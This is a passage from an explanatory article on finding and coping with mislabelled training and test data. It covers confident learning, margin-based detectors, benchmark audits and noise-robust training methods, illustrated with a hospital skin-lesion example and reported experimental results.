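| 7 | Atypical mole | 0.15 | 0.85 | Atypical mole |
| 8 | Atypical mole | 0.70 | 0.30 | Melanoma |

The threshold for melanoma is the average of 0.90, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.20, which is 0.60. The threshold for atypical mole is 0.75. The counts are:

| Recorded label | Likely melanoma | Likely atypical mole |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 2 | 1 |
| Atypical mole | 1 | 3 |

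Confident learning flags photographs 4 and 8 as possibly mislabeled. For photograph 3, the model slightly favors atypical mole, at 0.55, so simply comparing its top choice with the label would flag that photograph too. But the model usually gives atypical moles 0.85 or more, so 0.55 falls below the threshold and confident learning leaves the label alone.

The method also estimates the overall error rate. Only three of the four photographs recorded as melanoma entered the count, so the method scales the first row up by a third, to 2.67 and 1.33. The estimate is then 2.33 wrong labels in eight, or 29%. The same numbers give the transition matrix. For example, one of an estimated 3.67 true melanomas, or 27%, is labeled atypical mole.

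The engineer can delete the suspect examples or send them to an expert. Northcutt and colleagues found that ranking them by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest other probability, lowest first, works well. This puts photograph 4 (−0.60) ahead of photograph 8 (−0.40). After deletion, they give more weight to the classes that lost the most examples. If 18% of true melanomas had wrong labels, each remaining melanoma counts about 1.22 times (1/0.82).

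Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The model's probabilities can be inaccurate as long as they fall on the correct side of the thresholds. Each label must also be more common among examples of its own class than among those of any other class. Finally, the chance of an error must depend only on the true class, which fails if, for example, blurred photographs are mislabelled more often than sharp ones.

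Confident learning can also expose a fault in the list of classes. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the label "projectile". Since a missile is a projectile, the annotators had not really made a mistake.

### Scores from training and from the network's features

The way a network's scores change during training gives another clue, and it needs no held-out data. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, measure the margin of each example in every pass over the data. The margin is the score of the recorded label minus the highest other score:

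M_t = z_t(label) − max over k ≠ label of z_t(k)

They average it over T passes:

AUM = (1/T) Σ_t M_t

A network usually learns the common pattern before it memorises wrong labels. For much of training, it therefore gives a mole labelled "melanoma" a higher score for mole than for melanoma, so the example's average margin is low or negative. The average is more reliable than the margin at any one point, because the margins of a correctly labelled and a wrongly labelled example can cross several times during training.

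Pleiss and colleagues set the cutoff for the margin by creating examples whose labels are certainly wrong. With ten diagnoses and 10,000 photographs, they would pick 909 photographs at random and relabel them all as an eleventh class that does not exist. The network can raise the score of that class only by memorising. They compute the value below which 99% of the fake examples' margins lie, and flag every real example at or below it. They stop training when the learning rate is first reduced, before the network memorises much. They then check the 909 relabelled photographs in a second run, with different fake examples.

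With 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a network trained on all the pictures reached 56.7% accuracy. After Pleiss and colleagues removed the flagged pictures, accuracy rose to 87.5%, close to the 90.3% of a network trained on only the correct labels. With 40% confusable-class noise, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 56.3% to 58.7%. If 40% of birds have the label "dog", the network learns to give every bird a fairly high score for dog, so the mislabelled birds have much higher margins than the fake examples and the threshold misses them. With 20% confusable-class noise, the method still reached 89.7%.

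*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the vector that enters the last layer. It assumes that photographs of the same true class still lie close together there, even if the final scores have adapted to wrong labels. The method compresses these vectors to a few dimensions, one of which is the line between the averages of the two classes. It then fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class in a way that limits the influence of stray points. It flags a photograph that is more than twice as likely under the other class's distribution as under that of the class it is labelled as. To reduce the effect of chance, it averages over ten random compressions.

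Chaudhry and colleagues mislabelled 5% of the images in four medical data sets at random and compared their method with the default version of confident learning. On chest X-rays, with one pre-trained network, their method found 84.7% of the wrong labels and confident learning found 42.3%. But 94.2% of the images confident learning flagged were mislabelled, compared with 84.1% for their method. Much of the difference comes from the cutoff each method uses to flag an image, because the two often ranked the images about equally well. In a separate test with 10% wrong labels, retraining on the cleaned X-rays reduced test errors by 33.8% with their method and 6.2% with confident learning.

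The advantage shrank for networks trained from scratch, and every method did poorly on a breast data set with only 546 training images. The method handles only two classes at a time, so hospital A would have to run it once for each diagnosis, comparing that diagnosis with all the others. Chaudhry and colleagues did not try earlier layers, which Ortego and colleagues had found less affected by wrong labels.

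### Comparing the detectors

Researchers often test a new detector against one or two others, with different thresholds, which makes the results hard to compare. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) required every method to flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, so if 20% of the labels are wrong, each method flags 20% of the examples. They scored each method by the share of wrong labels it missed. Every missed error then means one correct label flagged in its place, so a method that misses 25% of the errors is also wrong about 25% of its flags.

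Pickler and colleagues broke the existing methods for finding wrong labels into three choices. The first is whether the model's probabilities come from one training run on all the data or from held-out predictions. The second is the measure of disagreement between prediction and label, which can be the loss, the margin, or whether the top prediction differs from the label. The third is whether the score uses only the last training epoch or combines all of them. They tested combinations of these choices, eight of them new, in 17 settings with image and tabular data.

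The most reliable combination was new. It averages a photograph's probabilities over all passes in a single training run, takes logarithms, and computes the margin from the result. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that four of the methods missed:

| Data and errors | Loss at the last pass | Average margin | Margin of average probabilities | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
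| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 9.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% confusable-class | 13.3 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 23.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% confusable-class | 49.3 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | 15.8 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 27.8 |
| Clothing photographs, 38% real errors | 32.3 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 41.6 |
| Food photographs, 19% real errors | 43.8 | 37.7 | 35.1 | 66.3 |

Fixing the number of flags makes the comparison somewhat unfair, because confident learning sets its own number. Pickler and colleagues also let it do so and had the winning method flag equally many examples. Confident learning still missed more of the wrong labels, 68% against 40% on the food photographs but only 52% against 50% on the clothing photographs.

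A clustering method beat the overall winner on several of the tabular datasets, and on the food photographs the loss computed from the averaged probabilities missed slightly fewer errors (33.1%). No method can do much when most of the labels in a class are wrong. One class of clothing had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most detectors did no better there than picking at random.

Real errors were harder to find than most of the artificial ones. If hospital A flags 800 photographs because its audit gave an error rate of 8%, and the detector misses a quarter of the errors, the dermatologists will find about 600 wrong labels among the 800 and leave about 200 elsewhere in the data. Checking those 800 photographs would cut the error rate from 8% to about 2%. The benchmark assumes that the relabelling is perfect and that the noise rate is known, which is another reason to audit a random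 sample first.

Pickler and colleagues also found that held-out predictions, which require several training runs, usually did not improve detection. This may be partly because each model then trains on less data. The result may not hold when class sizes are very uneven. On the ostracod images, where the largest class has over 22,000 times as many examples as the smallest, Hu and colleagues found that a simple vote among cross-validated models caught more errors than the specialised detectors.

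### Rare examples that look like errors

A detector flags labels that disagree with the model's predictions, so it can also flag a correct label on an unusual photograph. If hospital A deletes everything that its detector flags, it may delete the pink melanomas that are most useful for training. In Pleiss and colleagues' tests on the original CIFAR-100, where most labels are correct, a filter based on repeated cross-validation discarded 27% of the pictures, and accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.8%. Their own method discarded 13%, and accuracy rose to 68.2%.

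The loss can be invisible in overall accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a network on the ostracod data after removing the images that confident learning had flagged as mislabelled. Accuracy barely changed, from 96.0% to 95.2%, but the share of images recognised in each genus, averaged across genera, fell from 77.8% to 69.0%. We would expect this if the cleaning removed correctly labelled images of rare genera.

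*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason why such examples matter. Many natural data sets contain a great many rare kinds of example, known as a long tail, which together make up a substantial share of the data. Suppose only one of the 10,000 photographs shows a melanoma of some unusual shape. The network cannot learn this shape from the other melanomas, so it has to memorise that photograph's label to recognise the next melanoma like it. Memorising the label means that a network trained with the photograph gives it the recorded label, while one trained without it probably would not.

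A network that did not memorise labels unsupported by the rest of the data would be safe from isolated wrong labels, but it would get the rare kinds of example wrong. It cannot tell the two apart during training. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that a mislabelled example and a useful example of a rare kind look statistically the same. Feldman proved that on long-tailed data an algorithm has to memorise unsupported labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. His argument assumes that most labels are correct, and if many are wrong, memorising does more harm than good.

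In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained thousands of networks on random subsets of real picture datasets. They gave each picture a memorisation score, which is how much more often networks predicted its label when trained with the picture than without it. Removing the highest-scoring pictures and retraining lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The high-scoring pictures included mislabelled ones and outliers, but also many that helped networks classify similar-looking test pictures. A high memorisation score is therefore a poor reason to delete an example.

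Second-split forgetting separates mislabelled examples from rare ones better. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) describes the method, which trains a network on one half of the data until it fits every label, then continues training on the other half only. The method records how soon the network forgets each example from the first half. The network forgets mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones much more slowly.

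The difference comes from training on the second half. Suppose the first half contains an ordinary mole labelled "melanoma" and a correctly labelled pink melanoma. The second half has many ordinary moles with the right label, and training on them moves the network's prediction for the first photograph back towards "mole". Few photographs there resemble the pink melanoma, so training on them does little to change the network's prediction for it. The researchers proved this for a simple linear classifier, assuming that the second half contains no mislabelled or rare examples, which is not true of real data. The method could also fail for a rare example that closely resembles a common example of another class, as a pink melanoma can resemble a basal cell carcinoma.

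The final decision is best left to an expert, who can keep rare examples and correct wrong labels without discarding the photographs. Software is a poor substitute. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong labels in a test set distort the measured accuracy and can make the worse of two models score higher. Suppose that hospital A tests two models on 1,000 photographs, 80 of which have wrong labels. Model X gives the right diagnosis for 90% of the correctly labelled photographs and 90% of the wrongly labelled ones, and it never repeats a wrong label. It scores 828, although 900 of its answers are right. Model Y is right on 810 of the 920 correctly labelled photographs. It also repeats the wrong label on 40 of the other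 80, because it has learnt the doctors' habit of recording certain melanomas as atypical moles. Model Y therefore scores higher, at 850, although at most 850 of its answers are right.

Test sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so experts can often relabel the whole test set, but benchmark makers have seldom done so. In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to search widely used test sets. They found pervasive label errors that affected the ranking of models, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026). Language-model benchmarks have the same problem, partly because their makers often copy questions, with their errors, from older benchmarks.

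Land and Bikel look for questions on which stronger models agree less with the official answer than weaker ones do. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and fitted a curve from educational testing to each question:

P(model m gives the official answer) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ_m − b))

Here θ_m is the model's general ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how steeply the curve rises, c is the rate of agreement for the weakest models, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The ceiling d is the rate of agreement for an arbitrarily strong model. It is near 1 for a hard question with a correct official answer and near 0 for a question whose official answer is wrong. Land and Bikel fit the curve once with d fixed at 0 and once with d fixed at 1, and rank the questions by how much better the first fit is.

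The official answer was wrong for 98% of the 100 most suspicious questions and 95% of the top 200. In one of them, the official answer is that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. The errors were less clear further down the list. Of all 874 questions for which the wrong-answer curve fitted better, 81% had either a wrong answer or no single best one. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the official answer did nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. But all these figures rely on the judgment of a language model, GPT-5.4, which used the assessments of several other strong models. A mistake that strong models share would count as an error in the benchmark, so the true precision may be lower.

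They also found a reward model that behaves like model Y. Reward models score the answers of other models, and most of them chose the official answer on about 38% of the wrongly labelled preference questions. This one chose it on 78%. It may have seen the benchmark questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

Some audits look for more than wrong labels. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. The faults included wrong answers, unclear instructions, missing software, and tests that reject correct solutions. Removing the faulty tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench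 Verified, a set of programming tasks, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents at a computer's command line.

The agent's individual reports are less reliable than Land and Bikel's top 200. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 faults, and the agent found 14 of them. Of its 24 reports on those tasks, 58.3% matched a fault on the maintainers' list. Since the list was incomplete, Wang and colleagues checked the reports on seven other tasks by hand and judged 72.7% of those reports fully correct. A benchmark maintainer would therefore have to check each report before deleting a task.

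Badly written questions can also change rankings, even when the official answer is correct. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that teachers follow when writing exams. The tested models scored lower on questions that broke several rules, and dropping questions with writing errors changed the rankings by more than chance would. The best judge model agreed with human reviewers on about 82% of the writing checks, while always answering "no flaw" would have agreed on 74%.

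Repairs can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test, adds options to each question that a language model wrote as wrong answers. Balepur and colleagues found that some of these options were implausible and that others were correct, so some questions had more than one right answer.

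## Training when some labels are wrong

Hospital A's training set would still contain some wrong labels after a round of relabelling, and many teams have no time to relabel. Most methods for training on such data do one of four things: change the loss to allow for known error rates, use a loss that random errors can't bias, keep the network close to what it learned early in training, or train mainly on the examples the network fits most easily. The fair baseline for all of them is ordinary training, stopped before the network memorises the wrong labels, which is often hard to beat.

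### Correcting the loss with the transition matrix

Forward correction treats the network's output p as an estimate of the true diagnosis and uses the transition matrix to work out how likely each recorded label would then be. The loss is:

ℓ(x, ỹ) = −log Σ_i T(i, ỹ) p(i | x)

Hospital A labels 18% of its melanomas as atypical moles. Suppose it always labels atypical moles correctly, and the network gives a photograph labelled "atypical mole" a probability of 0.9 for melanoma and 0.1 for atypical mole. Under plain cross-entropy, the loss is 2.3 and the gradient on the melanoma score is 0.9, so training lowers that score. Forward correction computes the probability of the label as 0.18 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.262. This reduces the loss to 1.34 and the gradient to 0.28, because the correction accounts for the chance that a melanoma received this label.

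With unlimited data, forward correction would recover the true class probabilities even though some labels are wrong. The average loss is lowest when the predicted label frequencies match the recorded ones, and if the matrix of mislabelling rates has an inverse, only the true probabilities produce that match. Backward correction instead applies the inverse matrix to the losses. The inverse usually has negative entries, so the loss has no lower limit and training can break down.

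Many researchers blamed the poor results of these methods on errors in the estimated matrix. Feng and colleagues tested this in 2026 by giving forward correction the true matrix used to corrupt the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy at first rose above that of plain training, but then it fell, and after 800 passes over the data it was no better than plain training.

This happens because the training set contains each photograph only once, with one label, and a large network can choose its probabilities for each photograph separately. The sum inside the logarithm is a weighted average of the entries in one column of the matrix, so it is largest when the network gives all the probability to the class with the largest entry. For a photograph labelled atypical mole, the entries are 0.18 for melanoma and 1 for atypical mole. The loss is therefore lowest when the network is certain of atypical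 mole, so it memorises the 180 mislabelled melanomas just as it would under plain training. The same happens with symmetric noise, because with ten classes and a noise rate below 90%, the largest entry in each column belongs to the recorded label.

Some matrices lead to stranger results. In an example from Feng and colleagues, 45% of birds but only 40% of dogs carry the label "dog", so the loss is lowest when the model calls every picture labelled "dog" a bird.

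Forward correction works better when the network can't memorise the training labels. When Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen, pre-trained network, the correction improved accuracy, mainly at high noise rates, and improved calibration more consistently. With mixup added, this set-up reached 85.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, compared with 62.9% for plain training of a whole network. But frozen features limit what the model can learn. On Clothing1M, a million photographs from shopping websites with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong, the frozen version scored 61.9% and plain training 69.0%.

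Collecting more labels per picture also helps. As Feng and colleagues went from one noisy label per picture to ten, the accuracy of forward correction approached that of a network trained on only the correctly labelled examples, and its expected calibration error was markedly lower. Hospital A could use this result if several doctors labelled each photograph independently, but ten labels from doctors who share the same habit would help much less.

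### Losses that random errors cannot bias

A loss is symmetric if its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the model predicts. Mean absolute error is symmetric. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, which gives 2(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the labelled class. With ten classes, its sum over the labels is always 18.

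Symmetric noise does little to such a loss. Let R be the average loss on the true labels. A share 1 − τ of the examples keep their true label. The rest receive each of the other c − 1 labels with equal chance, and the losses for those labels add up to C minus the loss for the true one. The average loss on the noisy labels is therefore:

R_noisy = (1 − τ) R + τ/(c − 1) × (C − R) = (1 − τc/(c − 1)) R + τC/(c − 1)

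The noise multiplies R, the mean absolute error on the true labels, by one number and adds another, and neither number depends on the model. As long as the multiplier is positive, the model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the true ones. The multiplier is positive when the noise rate τ is below (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. For ten classes, that limit is 90%. At 40% noise, the noisy mean absolute error is 0.56 R + 0.8. Cross-entropy doesn't have this guarantee, because its sum over all the labels depends on the prediction and has no upper limit.

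The proof is about averages over unlimited data. On a finite training set, the mean absolute error also reaches zero when the network reproduces every recorded label, so memorisation still gives the lowest loss. In practice, the loss protects the network because labels to which it gives a low probability have little influence on training. If p is the probability of the labelled class, an example pushes that class's score up by 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.01 this is 0.02, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy. Unfortunately, a correctly labelled pink melanoma has just as little influence if the network gives its label the same low probability.

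The mean absolute error also encourages overconfidence. Unlike cross-entropy, it is lowest when the model is certain of the most common diagnosis, even if only 70% of such lesions have it. The proof also does not cover confusable-class noise. When these errors make the wrong label more common than the right one, as they do for some borderline lesions at hospital A, minimising the mean absolute error trains the model to predict the wrong label.

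Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term to ordinary cross-entropy in which the label and the prediction swap places. This term can require the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, so programmers replace it with a fixed negative number. The second term then becomes a multiple of the mean absolute error, making the loss a compromise between that and cross-entropy. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested it along with nine other methods on seven medical data sets. On PathMNIST, which has nine types of tissue from bowel cancer slides in roughly equal numbers, symmetric cross-entropy with 50% symmetric noise averaged 58.8% over the last five passes, against 52.3% for plain training. At an earlier pass, the two had reached 94.3% and 93.0%, so the choice of when to stop made far more difference here than the choice of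 loss.

### Stopping early

Early stopping needs no change to the loss:

1. Set aside a random part of the labelled data for validation, including its wrong labels.
2. After each pass over the remaining data, save the network and measure how often it agrees with the validation labels.
3. Stop when agreement has not improved for several passes, and use the saved network that agreed most often.

Under symmetric noise, noisy labels can still be used to compare networks, because the error rate is itself a symmetric loss. It counts a wrong prediction as one error and a right one as none. With ten classes and 40% noise, a network's expected agreement with the noisy labels is 0.04 plus 0.56 times its true accuracy, so the best network still scores highest, apart from chance variation.

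Ma and colleagues measured how much accuracy this recovers for plain training:

| Data | Wrong labels | Best pass | Pass chosen with mislabelled validation data | Last five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 50% symmetric | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| PathMNIST | 50% dependent on the picture | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| DRTiD (eye disease) | Real | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| Kaggle DR+ (eye disease) | Real | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
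| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Real | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

Early stopping came close to the best pass on the first three. On the chest X-rays, whose labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports, it chose a worse pass than the last one. Errors that depend on the picture can also lead to the wrong choice of network, as in the Fashion-MNIST experiment. The 400 photographs that hospital A's dermatologists audited would be a better validation set. With 400 correct labels, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. This estimate is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to choose between two similar networks.

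Stopping training early is not always best. Young ostracods look different from adults, and Hu and colleagues note that annotators often confuse the young of certain genera. If most examples of such a subgroup have the same wrong label, the network learns the error early in training, and one method for this case is to stop late. Hu and colleagues tested this method and another that looks for an early stopping point without validation data. On a ResNet-50 network, the two methods reached 95.1% and 95.5% respectively, slightly below plain training at 96.0%.

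### Early-learning regularisation

Stopping early also ends the network's learning from correct labels. Early-learning regularisation, which Liu and colleagues developed, lets training continue but penalises the network for abandoning its earlier predictions:

1. For each photograph, keep a target t, which is a running average of the probabilities the network has given it so far. After each pass, t becomes βt + (1 − β)p, where β is a number such as 0.7.
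2. Train on the loss −log p(ỹ) + λ log(1 − Σ_k p(k) t(k)), where λ sets the strength of the second term. This term falls as the prediction p and the target t agree more.

Suppose there are only two diagnoses, λ is 3, and both the network's prediction and its target for a photograph are 0.8 for melanoma. If the label is wrongly "atypical mole", cross-entropy pushes the melanoma score down by 0.8 and the second term pushes it up by 0.9, so the wrong label has almost no effect. If the label is correctly "melanoma", cross-entropy pushes the score up by only 0.2, and the second term raises this to 1.1. Correct labels therefore keep their influence after the network has learned them, whereas with cross-entropy alone the wrong labels would take over.

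Liu and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. It did not memorise the wrong labels, and it predicted the true classes of both the correctly and the wrongly labelled pictures with high accuracy. But the method relies on the early predictions being right. If the network misclassifies pink melanomas as basal cell carcinomas early in training, the second term makes that error harder to correct. The term is also lowest when prediction and target are both certain, so the finished model may be overconfident.

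### Training on the examples with small losses

Small-loss selection uses the same early phase differently. Networks usually fit correct labels first, so a small loss suggests that a label is right. Co-teaching applies this idea to two networks at once:

1. Start two networks with different random weights.
2. In each batch of examples, each network picks the ones on which its own loss is smallest. With batches of 128 and an estimated noise rate of 20%, it picks 102.
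3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one picked.
4. In the first few passes, use nearly all the examples, and then gradually drop more until the dropped share equals the noise rate.

The exchange matters because a network that trained on its own picks would reinforce its own mistakes.

DivideMix keeps the doubtful photographs and discards only their labels:

1. Train two networks in the ordinary way for a few passes.
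2. Compute every example's loss under one network and fit two bell curves to the losses. The probability w that an example belongs to the lower curve serves as the probability that its label is right. The other network uses this result, and vice versa.
3. For examples with w above a threshold, such as 0.5, combine the label and the network's prediction in the proportions w and 1 − w.
4. For the others, replace the label with the average prediction of the two networks.
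5. Train with mixup, blending the labels as well as the pictures, and return to step 2 at the next pass.

DivideMix did best in most columns of the CIFAR comparison that Feng and colleagues present. These are some of the accuracies, with a later variant of Co-teaching:

| Data and wrong labels | Plain training | Mixup alone | Forward correction | Co-teaching variant | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
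| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 86.8% | 95.6% | 86.8% | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 79.4% | 87.1% | 79.8% | 85.7% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 62.9% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 67.4% | 93.2% |

At 20% label noise, mixup alone improved on plain training by nearly as much as DivideMix did, but at 80% DivideMix was far ahead. On Clothing1M, DivideMix reached 74.8% accuracy, 5.7 points above plain training.

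The benchmark by Ma and colleagues is less favourable to Co-teaching and DivideMix. On PathMNIST with 50% picture-dependent noise, and with the stopping point chosen on mislabelled validation data, Co-teaching reached 89.6% and DivideMix 88.4%, compared with 76.3% for plain training. With 50% symmetric noise, though, plain training reached 93.0%, ahead of DivideMix at 90.2% and Co-teaching at 87.7%. Co-teaching was also given the true noise rate, which hospital A could only estimate from an audit.

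### Rare classes

Small-loss selection can remove a rare class from training. Ma and colleagues tested it on DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion photographs where one of the seven classes is much larger than the others. With 20% picture-dependent noise, Co-teaching averaged 73.1% over the last passes, compared with 80.0% for plain training. For two of the rare classes, Co-teaching discarded all the correctly labelled photographs early on, and the final network recognised none of them. The network had seen so few examples of these classes that their correct labels gave larger losses than most wrong labels did.

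To check that class sizes were responsible, Ma and colleagues removed pictures from PathMNIST until its largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. Co-teaching had beaten plain training in every class of the original set. On the reduced set, it still had higher overall accuracy but did worse than plain training on the rare classes.

Skin diagnosis is an even worse case. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026, May version) used ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images with eight diagnoses, and gave 40% of the training images the label of a similar diagnosis. Co-teaching was 68.1% accurate but never recognised squamous cell carcinoma (a cancer), dermatofibroma (a harmless skin nodule) or vascular lesions. Plain training found 52.6% of the squamous cell carcinomas. Averaged over the eight diagnoses, Co-teaching recognised 35.1% of the cases and plain training 53.6%.

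Li and Wang give conflicting class sizes, so the exact degree of imbalance is unclear. But Co-teaching failed in the same way with three different pre-trained networks. It reached 94.1% on blood cell images with the same rate of confusable-class noise but much more even class sizes, so the noise alone can't explain the failure.

### Frozen networks

Many hospitals take a large pre-trained image model, known as the backbone, keep it frozen, and train only a small classifier on its output. Li and Wang did this with DINOv2, a general image model, and tested whether the loss still separated correct labels from wrong ones. The loss distributions of the two groups overlapped by 53% with 20% symmetric noise and by 61% with 40% confusable-class noise, where 0% would mean perfect separation and 100% none.

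Li and Wang's figures don't support a claim as strong as their conclusion that the small-loss criterion "fundamentally fails" for frozen models. With 40% symmetric noise, 95.2% of the labels were correct among the 39% of examples with the smallest losses. With 40% confusable-class noise, 82.2% were correct among a similar share of examples. Keeping examples whose label matches the prediction of a simple classifier instead gave 82.2% and 79.2% correct labels, respectively. This alternative depends less on the type of noise, but it was never more precise in these comparisons.

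The ranking of the training methods did change with the type of noise. Li and Wang used the agreement test to build a cascade. A linear classifier trains on all the examples, a second classifier trains only on those where the first agrees with the label, and a third trains on those where the second agrees. The table gives the share of cases recognised on ISIC2019, averaged over the eight diagnoses. Label smoothing, in the third column, trains the model to give the labelled class a probability slightly below 1.

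| Wrong labels | Plain training | Label smoothing | Co-teaching | DivideMix | Early-learning regularisation | Agreement cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None planted | 68.4% | 69.3% | 63.2% | 62.1% | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| 20% symmetric | 53.9% | 54.2% | 59.2% | 56.5% | 58.0% | 58.4% |
| 40% symmetric | 45.4% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 49.7% | 55.6% | 51.9% |
| 20% confusable-class | 61.2% | 62.0% | 46.8% | 58.2% | 58.7% | 61.7% |
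| 40% confusable-class | 53.6% | 55.1% | 35.1% | 52.1% | 53.3% | 56.7% |

Early-learning regularisation beat the cascade by 3.7 points at 40% symmetric noise but lost to it by 3.4 points at 40% confusable-class noise. Both differences were larger than chance variation across five repeated runs would explain. Under confusable-class noise, plain training with label smoothing came within two points of the cascade and was slightly ahead at the 20% rate. With another backbone, BiomedCLIP, the cascade did no better than plain training at 40% confusable-class noise (51.5% against 51.8%).

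The first row shows that when the labels were good, every method except label smoothing made the model worse, by 2 to 6 points. Using these methods as a precaution can therefore do harm.

The ranking did not reverse on the blood cells, where class sizes are more even. Early-learning regularisation was best under every kind of noise that Li and Wang tried. At 40% confusable-class noise, it scored 96.3%, compared with 82.3% for plain training.

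### Wrong labels that are easy to learn

Small-loss selection can also fail when no class is rare to begin with. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, damaged CIFAR-10 pictures with blur, frost, low contrast and other effects, and had four trained models label them. For each picture, they used the label from one model chosen at random. They compared the result with an older benchmark, in which the wrong labels come from weak models that label undamaged pictures. In every row below, the new networks trained on the undamaged pictures:

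| Source of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models | 11% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Frost | 10% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Weak models | 48% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Random pixel noise | 49% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Low contrast | 47% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |

With about half the labels wrong, Co-teaching was slightly better than plain training on the older benchmark and 16 points worse on both kinds of damaged picture. The wrong labels tended to fall in one class. Pixel noise made the models label many different things "frog". The share of pictures with that label rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of them showed a frog. A network quickly learns to predict a label that common, so the wrong "frog" labels have small losses and Co-teaching keeps them.

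Islam and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the wrong labels suit the damaged pictures. This can't be the main cause here, because the networks in the table weren't trained on damaged pictures. It may matter for networks that are. Co-teaching fell to 22.1% when it was trained on low-contrast pictures.

The DivideMix column is harder to interpret. DivideMix scores 13 to 15 points below plain training even with about a tenth of the labels wrong, but it reaches 96.1% with 20% symmetric noise in the comparison by Feng and colleagues. The settings or the smaller training set of 22,500 pictures may have put it at a disadvantage.

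### Labels from real annotators

Researchers deliberately add most of the label errors in these experiments, and a method can look better on such errors than on real ones. CIFAR-N reduces this problem by using the mistakes people made when they relabelled the images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10, about 40% of the labels are wrong. Hu and colleagues chose DivideMix for their ostracod images because it did well on this version. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size that most people can tell apart, whereas the ostracods belong to 78 genera, some with only a handful of images, and only specialists can identify them.

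On the ostracods, DivideMix had an accuracy of 95.5%, close to the 96.0% of plain training. But its accuracy averaged over the genera was only 57.3%, against 77.8% for plain training. With a vision transformer instead of the first network, this average was 28.2%, against 75.3%. Co-teaching reached 71.8% on the first network and 71.7% on the vision transformer. None of the ten or so special methods beat plain training on this average with either network. All the networks started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, which probably helped plain training resist the errors. Only about 2% of the labels were wrong in the strict sense, so there was also little to gain from correcting for them.

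Hu and colleagues also tried forward correction, using a transition matrix they had measured by hand, but accuracy was only 84.2%. They take this as a sign that the errors depend on more than the genus. The comparison is weak, though, because that model was trained on 51 of the genera. Such a large drop is also surprising with so few wrong labels, so something else in the set-up may have caused it.

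The medical benchmark covers higher rates of real error. In DRTiD, community health workers graded diabetic eye disease in 1,600 training photographs, and experts agreed on the true grades for the test. These are the accuracies that Ma and colleagues found when they chose the stopping point on mislabelled validation data:

| Data | Plain training | Symmetric cross-entropy | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
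|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | 59.4% | 55.1% | 36.9% | 52.7% |
| Kaggle DR+ | 67.2% | 65.5% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| CheXpert | 34.3% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 33.6% |

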